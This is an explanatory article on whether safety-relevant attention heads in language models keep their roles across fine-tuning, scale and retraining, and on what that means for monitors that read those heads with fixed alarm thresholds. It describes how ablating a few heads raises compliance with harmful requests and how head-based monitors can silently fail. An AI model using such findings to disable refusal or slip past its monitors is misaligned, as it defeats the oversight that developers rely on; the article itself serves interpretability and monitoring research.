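# How stable safety-relevant attention heads are across fine-tuning, scale and model versions

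## What attention heads are and what it means for one to be stable

An attention head is one of many parallel units inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Each head selects the earlier parts of a text that are relevant to the current point and copies information from them. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers have linked a few of them to behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing harmful requests or ignoring instructions that an attacker has planted. Some monitors read those few heads directly. But developers often fine-tune their models, compress them, and replace them with bigger or newer ones. Whether the same heads still do the same jobs after these changes is partly an empirical question and partly a question of how to define "the same".

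### How a head works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, and the model predicts the next token from the final state. For example, Llama-2-7b, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and whose chat version is often used in work on safety heads, has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each of its 32 layers has 32 heads followed by an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. The model therefore has 1,024 heads, which researchers name by layer and index, so head 2-26 is head 26 of layer 2.

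Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that a head computes:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices in each head turn the residual vector at each position into a query, a key and a value, each 128 numbers long in Llama-2-7b (4,096 divided among 32 heads). To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position up to and including *i*, and a larger product means a better match. The head divides these products by √d_k, the square root of the key length (about 11.3 here), to keep them out of the range where the softmax has very small gradients. The softmax turns the scaled products into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses those weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, expands the result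 from 128 numbers back to 4,096, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

An attention head's query and key matrices determine which words it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two operations are separable, so further training can change one without changing the other. For example, a head might attend to the same words as before but copy different information from them.

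They also showed that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads makes no difference. Swapping heads 5 and 17 of a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's computation unchanged. A head's index therefore has no meaning outside the training run that produced it, and heads can't be matched by index across two models trained separately from scratch.

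### How researchers show that a head matters

Where a head attends is the weakest evidence of what it does. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) reports that a head may on average attend strongly to the word that determines what a pronoun refers to and still not help the model get the pronoun right.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. If a probe on one head's output can predict whether the model is about to refuse, then that output contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case. An earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations the probe reads and the refusal, and the probe would score just as well.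 To show that the head affects refusal, researchers have to change the head and observe the model's output.

The usual change is ablation, which means disabling the head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts. Flattening leaves the head running but stops it from favoring some tokens over others. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this by shrinking a head's query or key matrix almost to zero. The attention scores become nearly equal, so each of the *i* tokens visible from position *i* gets a weight of about 1/*i*, and the head copies a nearly even average of the information from those tokens.

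None of these methods removes a head cleanly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablation. It deletes information that later components needed, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also feed those components a value that acts as false information or that they never received in training, and the model then fails for a reason that has little to do with the head's importance. To estimate the second effect, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage, using the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model from 2019) on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, this replacement caused 11% of the damage that zeroing caused and 33% of the damage that mean ablation caused. The choice of method also changed how components ranked. The rank correlation with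 a reference ablation, which swapped the names in the prompt, was 0.59 for zeroing and 0.825 for mean ablation. Two teams using different methods could therefore list different top heads for the same model.

Removing any part of a network also does some damage to its performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares each ablation with the removal of a random set of components, matched in number and type. A claim about a safety head deserves less weight without a similar control.

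Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark, not just about the English grammar that both prompts share. For refusal, the pair might be a harmful request and a similarly worded harmless one.

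The direction of copying determines what the experiment shows. Pasting activations from an altered prompt into the normal run shows which components the behaviour needs, while pasting normal activations into the altered run shows which are enough to restore it. A head can be enough without being needed if another component can do the same job. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, even a good intervention that changes refusal shows only that it does so under the conditions tested, and gives no assurance about new attacks.

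Studies of refusal usually score a model by its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests it complies with. Zhou and colleagues count gibberish as a failed attack, so ablating too many heads can bring the ASR back down because the model stops producing coherent text.

Detectors have a different score, AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case (say, a prompt containing an attack) scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every score is 0.3 higher on a new model. But a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold may then start flagging everything.

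### What changes when the model changes

Fine-tuning continues training on new data and can change every weight, usually slightly. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, but the product can still change every entry and so affect any head in the layer. Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, at lower numerical precision, and in its simplest form involves no further training. Using a new seed means repeating all of training from different random numbers, which makes essentially every weight different.

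After fine-tuning, LoRA or quantization, head 14-7 of the new model is a modified version of head 14-7 of the old one, so we can ask whether it kept its role. If the new model was instead trained from a new seed, the two heads are unrelated despite sharing a number. A larger model may not even have the same number of layers. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024), which scores heads on how they attend to images, reports correlations above 0.8 between base models and their variants and below 0.1 between model families. If one matches heads by position, the arbitrary numbering would be enough to produce the low correlation, even if both families contained heads that did identical work.

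### Three meanings of "stable"

Suppose ablation shows that head 14-7 (an invented example) drives refusal in some model, and an engineer builds a monitor that raises an alarm when the head's output passes a threshold. The developer then changes the model. Same-head stability means that head 14-7 still drives refusal. Same-function stability means only that some head, perhaps 15-3, drives refusal. Monitor stability means that the old monitor still works on the new model with the same threshold.

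One of these can easily hold while another fails. If fine-tuning leaves head 14-7 controlling refusal but halves the size of its output, the head is stable but the monitor stops flagging requests. If the developer retrains from a new seed and 15-3 now controls refusal, the function has lasted, but the monitor still reads 14-7, which may have nothing to do with refusal. Some other component might also drive refusal after fine-tuning while 14-7 still carries some information about the harmful request. The monitor then keeps working, even though ablating 14-7 no longer changes anything.

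Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Rewired or Gated?*, though it isn't about refusal. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts contradicted a fact the model knew, such as which sport Lionel Messi plays. Eight or nine of the ten heads that most influenced the choice between prompt and memory were still in the top ten after tuning. But behaviour changed sharply, with the Llama model following a briefly stated falsehood 67.5% of the time before tuning and 26.3% after. Disabling the five main heads for following the prompt cut that rate by 31 percentage points in the base model and by only 10 in the tuned one, where the rate was already lower.

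Pandere and colleagues expect tools calibrated on a base model to work on its tuned version too. They may be right, but they infer this from the overlap in heads and did not try moving a monitor from one model to the other. A threshold set on the base model's activations could easily be wrong for the tuned model.

### Counting shared heads

Much of the evidence on same-head stability compares the top ten heads before a change with the top ten after. If both lists were drawn at random from 1,024 heads, each head on the second would have a 10 in 1,024 chance of being on the first, so the expected overlap is 10 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.1 heads. The two lists would have no heads in common about nine times in ten.

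Papers often report the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten heads that share five contain fifteen distinct heads, so their Jaccard index is 5/15.

| Heads shared, out of 10 | Jaccard index | Chance that two random lists share at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 | about 9% |
| 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 | about 1 in 13,000 |
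| 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 | about 1 in 150 million |
| 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |

An overlap of five heads is far more than chance would produce, but half the list has still changed. A paper can lead with either fact. The tiny probability of such an overlap arising by chance is little help to someone whose monitor reads all ten of the old heads.

Overlap greater than chance is also weak evidence of stability, but expecting perfect overlap may be too strict. Li and Subramani ran two scoring methods on the same models and tasks, and the resulting sets of heads and MLPs had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. If two studies used different methods, their lists might overlap little even if the model had not changed.

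Tied scores can have the opposite effect and create spurious overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied dense and sparse versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs and also has 1,024 heads (8 layers of 128). The two versions' top-ten lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had exactly equal scores, and the selection rule took tied heads in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both versions. When ties were broken at random, the index fell to 0.028, compared with about 0.005 for random lists.

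The alternative is to correlate the scores of all 1,024 heads, usually by rank. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the distance between two rankings as one minus their Spearman rank correlation, so identical rankings score 0 and random ones score 1 on average. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off at ten, but the top ten heads are only about 1% of the total, so the measure mostly reflects the order of heads that do very little.

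Two scores can correlate strongly overall but weakly among the items they rank highest. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows this for a related problem, scoring the similarity of pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Two such scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but at −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either score. Some of that drop is expected, since selecting the extremes on either score lowers a correlation by itself. List overlap and correlation can also rank models in opposite orders. In Pandere and colleagues' data, Qwen kept nine of its top ten heads and Llama eight, but the correlation over all heads was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

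Researchers have interpreted the evidence on stability in three ways. Some think fine-tuned models inherit their safety heads, so the head at a given layer and index keeps the function it had before fine-tuning. Others think the functions persist but the heads that perform them change, both during training and between models. A third view is that no single head is indispensable, because other components can compensate for much of the loss when that head stops working.

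## The view that fine-tuned models inherit their safety heads

On this view, pretraining settles which heads matter for safety, and later training mostly changes how strongly they act and what the rest of the network does with their output. The heads in a layer initially differ only in their random starting weights, and they take on different jobs during pretraining, over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually involves far less data and much smaller updates. If a head already picks out the violent part of a request, safety training can most easily produce a refusal by using that head, since building the same ability elsewhere would take many more changes. If this is right, a developer who has found the safety heads (those that some test links to refusal) in one chat model would know roughly where to look in any other model with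 the same base.

The claim dates from October 2024, when Zhou and colleagues published a method for finding safety heads and applied it to two chat models with a common base. Most of the other evidence concerns heads involved in different abilities, such as finding a fact in a long document. Researchers have followed those heads through more models and more kinds of training.

### How Ships and Sahara find safety heads

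The direct way to test a head is to ablate it and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on a few hundred harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat this way would take about 850 hours on one GPU. Their alternative, the Safety Head ImPortant Score (Ships), takes about 6 hours because the model doesn't have to generate any answers.

For a single harmful request *q*, Ships compares the model's output probabilities before and after flattening the attention of one head *h*:

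$$\text{Ships}(q,h)=D_{KL}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big)$$

Here θ is the full model and θ∖*h* is the model with head *h* disabled. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. A well-aligned model refuses almost every harmful request, so the argument is that any large change in its probabilities is probably a move towards complying. But a head would also score highly if disabling it turned the output into nonsense, so the score needs checking against the model's actual answers.

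Zhou and colleagues took requests from three public sets of harmful prompts, disabled the head with the highest Ships score for each request, and had the model write 128 tokens. The average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 for Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which refused less reliably to begin with. The disabled head could differ from one request to the next, so these figures don't show that any single head matters for harmful requests in general.

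A second version of Ships scores a head on a whole dataset. It stacks the model's final-layer activations into a matrix with one row per harmful request, then uses singular value decomposition to extract the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the requests. It repeats this with the head disabled and adds up the angles between the two sets of patterns. A larger total means the head has more influence on how the model represents harmful requests.

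Heads may also work together, so Zhou and colleagues added a search called Sahara (the Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm), which builds up a group one head at a time:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. Take each head in the model in turn, disable it together with everything already in the group, and compute the dataset-level score.
3. Add the head that gave the highest score.
4. Repeat until the group reaches the chosen size, usually no more than five.

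Five rounds of Sahara take about 5,000 evaluations, whereas testing every group of five among 1,024 heads would take about 9 trillion. This shortcut means Sahara can miss heads that matter only in combination.

Disabling the same head for every request raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7b-chat by 0.63 on one dataset and 0.58 on another, so the result does not depend on picking a new head each time. Disabling three heads raised it by 0.72 and 0.68. Disabling larger groups raised it slightly less, because the model began to produce gibberish. When Zhou and colleagues disabled each of the 1,024 heads individually, most made almost no difference, and head 2-26 had the largest effect. Disabling safety heads only slightly lowered the model's scores on five general tests of reading and reasoning, which is evidence that these heads do something more specific than support its general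 abilities.

### The overlap with Vicuna and the weight swap

Vicuna-7b-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat start from the same pretrained model but were tuned differently. Meta gave Llama-2-7b-chat extensive safety training, while Vicuna's developers tuned their model on conversations that users had shared. Heads that matter for safety in both models are therefore likely to come from the base model.

Zhou and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each model and reported a significant overlap, which they show in a diagram. They found the overlap with two ablation methods, although within Llama-2-7b-chat the two methods picked out largely different heads. The overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because random lists of ten rarely share even a few heads.

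A better rival explanation, however, is that some of the shared heads matter for processing text of all kinds. The dataset-level score measures how far the model's representation of harmful requests moves, in any direction. Only a few heads had much effect on ASR, so a top-ten list could easily include some of these general heads. Two models with the same base would probably share them however they had learned to refuse. Running the same comparison on harmless requests would help to separate the two explanations. If the lists overlapped just as much, the overlap would be weak evidence about safety in particular.

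In the weight swap, Zhou and colleagues combined the base model's attention weights with the aligned model's other weights, which undid all of alignment's changes to the heads. The hybrid stayed nearly as safe as the aligned model, so reverting every head to its pretrained state reduced safety much less than flattening one important head.

Pretraining alone can't be what teaches a model to refuse, because base models refuse far less reliably than their chat versions. The hybrid has the same attention weights as the base model, so whatever alignment contributed to its refusals must be in the MLPs and the other remaining weights. Plausibly, pretraining supplies heads that pick out what is harmful in a request, and alignment teaches the rest of the network to respond with a refusal. Zhou and colleagues favour a similar view, describing safety heads mainly as feature extractors.

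The swap measures how often the hybrid refuses, but not which heads it uses to refuse. A head's role can change even when its weights are frozen, because its input comes partly from MLPs in earlier layers, and the hybrid uses the tuned MLPs. Later work on retrieval heads has found examples of this.

### Retrieval heads through further training

A retrieval head copies information from a long text into the model's answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found such heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. A head copies a token from the hidden sentence if its strongest attention is on that token in the text when the model writes it. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence that it copies, so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token sentence scores 0.9. They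 averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

About 3% to 6% of heads passed. The score depends on where a head attends, which is weak evidence by itself, but Wu and colleagues also disabled the heads. With the top 50 disabled, every model they tested scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the hidden sentence, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

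They then compared base models with their descendants. The descendants included Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B after further pretraining on long texts, the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, and Mixtral, a larger model apparently built by duplicating and extending parts of Mistral-7B. The scores of a base model and its variants correlated above 0.8. Across model families the correlation was below 0.1, but that figure is uninformative because heads are numbered arbitrarily. The within-family figure is a Pearson correlation on raw scores, and roughly half or more of the heads score exactly zero, so the few high-scoring heads strongly influence it. It is therefore more relevant to the highest-scoring heads than a rank correlation over all heads would be.

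Some heads can drop out even when the correlation is 0.8. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how many did in Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters. They trained it on another 200 billion tokens to double the length of text it could handle, and at each checkpoint they listed the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores.

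After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the original 30 heads were still in the top 30. From then on, each checkpoint shared 28 or 29 of its top 30 (at least 93%) with the one before, but these small losses could add up. If every head that left was one of the original 30 and none came back, 13 would have gone by the end. So at least 17 of the original heads were in the final top 30, and probably more, compared with about one expected by chance.

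The heads' scores were less stable than the list of retrieval heads. Liang and colleagues found that the original retrieval heads scored higher on average as training went on, and that more heads passed the 0.1 threshold. They conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads do retrieval, and that further training amplifies them. Such amplification could make a monitor's fixed alarm threshold unreliable.

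The best retention figures come from *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, October 2026). The researchers trained small models of 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, with three different head widths and three runs of each. They looked for retrieval heads after pretraining on 100 billion tokens and again after 8 billion more tokens of long-text training. Of the 52 retrieval heads found across the nine runs after pretraining, 51 were still retrieval heads after the long-text training, and 14 new ones had appeared. The one lost head was in a run that had started with nine.

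Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-text training with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head frozen. Of the 65 retrieval heads found after normal training, 60 also appeared in the frozen version. This fits the weight-swap result that the attention matrices from pretraining were good enough and most of the useful learning could happen in other weights.

But in one run the number of retrieval heads rose from three to eight while those matrices were frozen, so at least five heads took on a measurable new role with their main weights unchanged. Some of them may have been just below the threshold before, and small scaling factors inside the attention layers could still change. Even so, engineers can't assume that a head still does only what it did before just because fine-tuning left its matrices unchanged.

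### Following instructions and keeping track of objects

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to instruction following. It studies "lexical task heads", whose output, when translated directly into words, describes the task the prompt has set. When a prompt asks for an antonym, for example, the output of head 13-22 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translates to words like "opposite" and "reverse". A head counts as a lexical task head if a task word is among its ten strongest words on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style.

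The heads affect the model's answer. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over prompts that specified a task, then amplified the result and inserted it into the model as it processed prompts that gave only the input, such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

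Yang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The base models already had lexical task heads, in largely the same locations and with comparable effects on the answer, so instruction tuning seems to have built on existing heads. The instruction-tuned versions had more of these heads for most tasks. Tuning may have recruited new heads, or it may have strengthened existing ones enough to meet a fairly lenient criterion.

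All 17 tasks in the main study were simple, such as translating a word or naming a capital city. Deciding whether to obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page is a different problem. A model might use inherited heads to work out what an instruction asks for and different components to decide whether to comply.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified a complete circuit in one model and tested it, unchanged, in three others. The circuit performs entity tracking, a task in which the prompt states what is in each of seven lettered boxes and the model has to output what one of them contains. In Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7b, the circuit consists of 72 heads in four groups. One group finds the position of the right object, another passes that position on, and a third uses it to retrieve the object's name.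 The fourth seems to gather information about the layout of the list of boxes.

The test was to replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output and measure the remaining accuracy. Faithfulness is this accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
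| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 0.01 or less, compared with the 0.14 expected from guessing among the boxes. The original circuit therefore accounts for most of the ability in all three fine-tuned models. Further experiments by Prakash and colleagues showed that each group of heads still had the same kind of function.

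When the authors searched for the circuits of the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. More than half of the heads were therefore new, and the original circuit does not account for all of the models' object tracking. An engineer who examined only the old heads would still learn a lot about how these models track objects, but would miss most of the heads that now contribute.

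Prakash and colleagues also ran an arithmetic-tuned model and the base model on the same prompt, then pasted the outputs of the tuned model's name-fetching heads into the same locations in the base model. The base model's accuracy rose to the level of the tuned model. That would be unlikely if fine-tuning had changed how these heads encode information, so one tool might be able to read both versions of a model. However, the experiment did not test a monitor with a fixed threshold.

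### How far this carries over to refusal

The direct evidence on safety heads is limited to one overlap between two 7-billion-parameter chat models with the same base, plus the weight swap. Llama-2 could be unusual, for example in how much of its refusal depends on a single head. The best reply is that other kinds of heads have also persisted wherever researchers have compared closely related models. Retrieval heads persist in the Llama, Mistral, Yi, Qwen and Hunyuan families, and lexical task heads persist in Gemma as well. The heads that Pandere and colleagues studied, which affect whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory, mostly stayed in the same positions after instruction tuning. It would therefore be a little surprising if safety heads did not persist too.

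A model needs to copy from earlier text and keep track of objects to predict ordinary documents, so pretraining will build heads for both. Recognizing that a passage is about violence or fraud probably also helps with prediction. Refusing to continue helps much less, so most of that behaviour has to come from later training. The inheritance view is therefore more convincing for heads that detect harmful content than for any heads that help to produce the refusal.

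The aim of the later training may matter too. The arithmetic models kept their entity-tracking heads, but their fine-tuning didn't target entity tracking. Safety training targets refusal directly, so it might rearrange the heads involved more thoroughly. The retrieval studies are somewhat reassuring, because long-text training exercises retrieval directly and the heads still stayed in place. Prakash and colleagues caution that only work on more tasks and models can show whether their result is typical.

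If a company fine-tunes an existing chat model on its own documents and the training is mild, the model's safety heads should overlap with its parent's at least as much as those of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna overlap with each other. Those two models were trained separately from the same base, so their differences reflect two rounds of training, while the company's model is only one round away from its parent. The overlap is less certain when the training tries to remove refusals, and a later section describes some further training that does change which heads matter for safety.

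### Heads that change from word to word

All of these comparisons average over many prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, object that averaging hides what a model does at any particular moment. They recorded which heads were copying from the hidden sentence at each step of the model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at some point. The sets of active heads at neighbouring steps had a Jaccard index of only 0.28.

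Lin and colleagues then disabled heads while the model was generating text. Disabling the heads active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number from the top of the average ranking. As they disabled more of the active heads, other heads started copying, including several from the top 20 in that ranking, but accuracy still fell to zero. They conclude that a fixed list can't substitute for the heads a model depends on at a given step.

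Part of this contrast follows from the method. The active heads at each step are defined as those attending to the word the model is about to write, so removing them is bound to hurt more than removing heads that are useful on average. The fixed list also captures more of the active heads than the headline figures suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the active heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.35 with the 20 highest-ranked heads. The highest possible index between a set of 13 and a set of 20 is 0.65, and an index of 0.35 means that eight or nine of the 13 active heads are on the list. Wu and colleagues had also noticed that weaker retrieval heads are active only in some contexts, while 12 heads in the long-text version of Llama-2-7B were active in every context they tried.

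More importantly, Lin and colleagues studied variation within one fixed model. A fine-tuned model could inherit the whole pattern, with the same heads switching on for the same words, and the averages would then match too. Their result does not count against inheritance, but it complicates the use of inherited heads. If safety heads vary in the same way, a monitor that reads ten of them at a single token will sometimes read mostly inactive heads, even in the model it was built for.

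## The view that functions last but move between heads

Training rewards accurate next-token prediction, regardless of which head performs a particular function. A function can gradually move from one head to another while the residual stream carries the same information throughout, so the model's accuracy doesn't suffer. On this view, training preserves the algorithm, the series of steps that takes the model from prompt to answer, because losing a step would make predictions worse. No similar pressure keeps a step in one particular head. A developer who accepts this would expect the next version of a model to refuse in much the same way as the last, but would search for its safety heads again.

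The best evidence comes from pretraining, because some developers publish checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training), so researchers can follow a single model over hundreds of billions of tokens. They have mostly studied tasks simple enough that they can work out the steps the model uses.

### The indirect-object circuit

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, concluded that the model uses a three-step algorithm:

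1. Identify the names in the sentence.
2. Rule out any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

They traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. Path patching changes what one head sends to one later component, using its output on a prompt with different names, and leaves the head's other connections alone. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that connection matters. Four kinds of head do most of the work:

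- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position, which marks the name as a repeat.
- **Induction heads** produce the same signal by a different route. They look for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to whatever came after it. Models normally use them to continue repeated patterns.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last token. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
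- **Name-mover heads** also act at the last token. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit they had identified with averages, the model kept 87% of its preference for the correct name. They describe the algorithm by the types of heads involved and the connections between them, so other researchers can test the description on a model in which different heads fill those roles.

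### Following the algorithm through training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran that test on Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each, spread over 300 billion training tokens. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

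At each checkpoint, they scored every connection between heads and MLPs with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried activations from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then searched among the highest-scoring connections for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, using no more than 5% of all connections.

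In Pythia-160m, heads changed roles even though performance held up. Head 4-6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5-9 was the main successor head, meaning it raised the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". This behaviour helps with the task about years. Head 5-9 lost it towards the end of training, as head 11-0 gained more of it.

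To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the indirect-object circuit:

- how much of all heads' direct effect on the output comes from name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads (which lower the score of a repeated name);
- how much of the effect on name-mover heads comes from S-inhibition heads;
- how much of the effect on S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

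The researchers re-identified each kind of head at every checkpoint they tested. A measure would therefore stay high if a new head took over a function, and fall if the model began to solve the task in an unfamiliar way. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all three measures stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed. The measure for the output was above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. So the function was stable in Pythia-160m even though head 4-6 was not.

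The measures are fairly coarse, however. If a known kind of head accounts for 60% of the effect at some link, unclassified heads account for the other 40%, and that part of the algorithm could change unnoticed. The criterion at the last link is also lenient, because a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to qualify. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm on only one of their four tasks. On the task about years, total successor behaviour in the circuits eventually declined while performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have had a larger effect, but the model might also have come to rely on something else.

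### What changes with size

The larger Pythia models use much the same algorithm for the indirect-object task as Pythia-160m, although Pythia-160m's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in theirs. Name-mover heads appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size.

Circuit membership was more stable in larger models. Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint's circuit with the earlier ones using the Jaccard index, and found higher overlap and fewer sudden drops as size increased. There were exceptions, such as the pronoun circuit, which changed substantially even late in training. The index counts MLPs as well as heads, so it doesn't show how much of the extra stability comes from the heads.

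Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for both the indirect-object and verb tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so only the 0.9 would be hard to get by chance. Still, all four correlations are positive, and Tigges and colleagues attribute this to more heads sharing each role in a larger model. If refusal follows the same pattern, a monitor that reads five heads would cover less of the function in a larger model, even if those five never changed.

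### How one head replaced another

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a role moving between heads. It covers how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". To choose correctly, a model has to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) past another noun to the verb's position.

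Yao and colleagues tested every head in two ways. With mean ablation, they measured how much of the preference for the correct verb disappeared. With activation patching from the same sentence with the opposite number, they measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. A head's score is the lower of the two percentages. These are the scores of the three main heads in Pythia-1b:

| Training step | Tokens so far | Head 15-7 | Head 15-2 | Head 13-7 |
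|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 38 billion | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model was already 99% accurate at step 2,000 and still about 95% accurate at the end, so someone who watched only its answers would have had no reason to suspect that the main head had changed.

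The MLP neurons that supply the head with information were much more stable. At step 18,000, Yao and colleagues found 21 neurons that accounted for at least half of the effect at the subject, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. They blocked one head at a time and showed that important neurons acted first through head 15-7 and later through head 13-7. This is what one would expect if functions outlast heads. A neuron writes to the residual stream, which every later head can read, so a new head can pick up the same information without any change in the neuron.

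Head 13-7 did the same job as heads 15-7 and 15-2, but in a slightly different way. The earlier heads took the number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, head 13-7 also took it from the preposition, which had about half the effect of the subject. A detector that expected the new head to behave exactly like the earlier ones could therefore fail.

Yao and colleagues also followed ten versions of Pythia-410m, each trained from a different seed. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. This comparison overstates the change, because the third head often does very little. In Pythia-1b, the final third-placed head scored only 6%. The leading head, which is more informative, stayed the same in four of the ten smaller models and changed in six. A role can therefore stay in one head for nearly all of pretraining, but engineers can't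 rely on it doing so.

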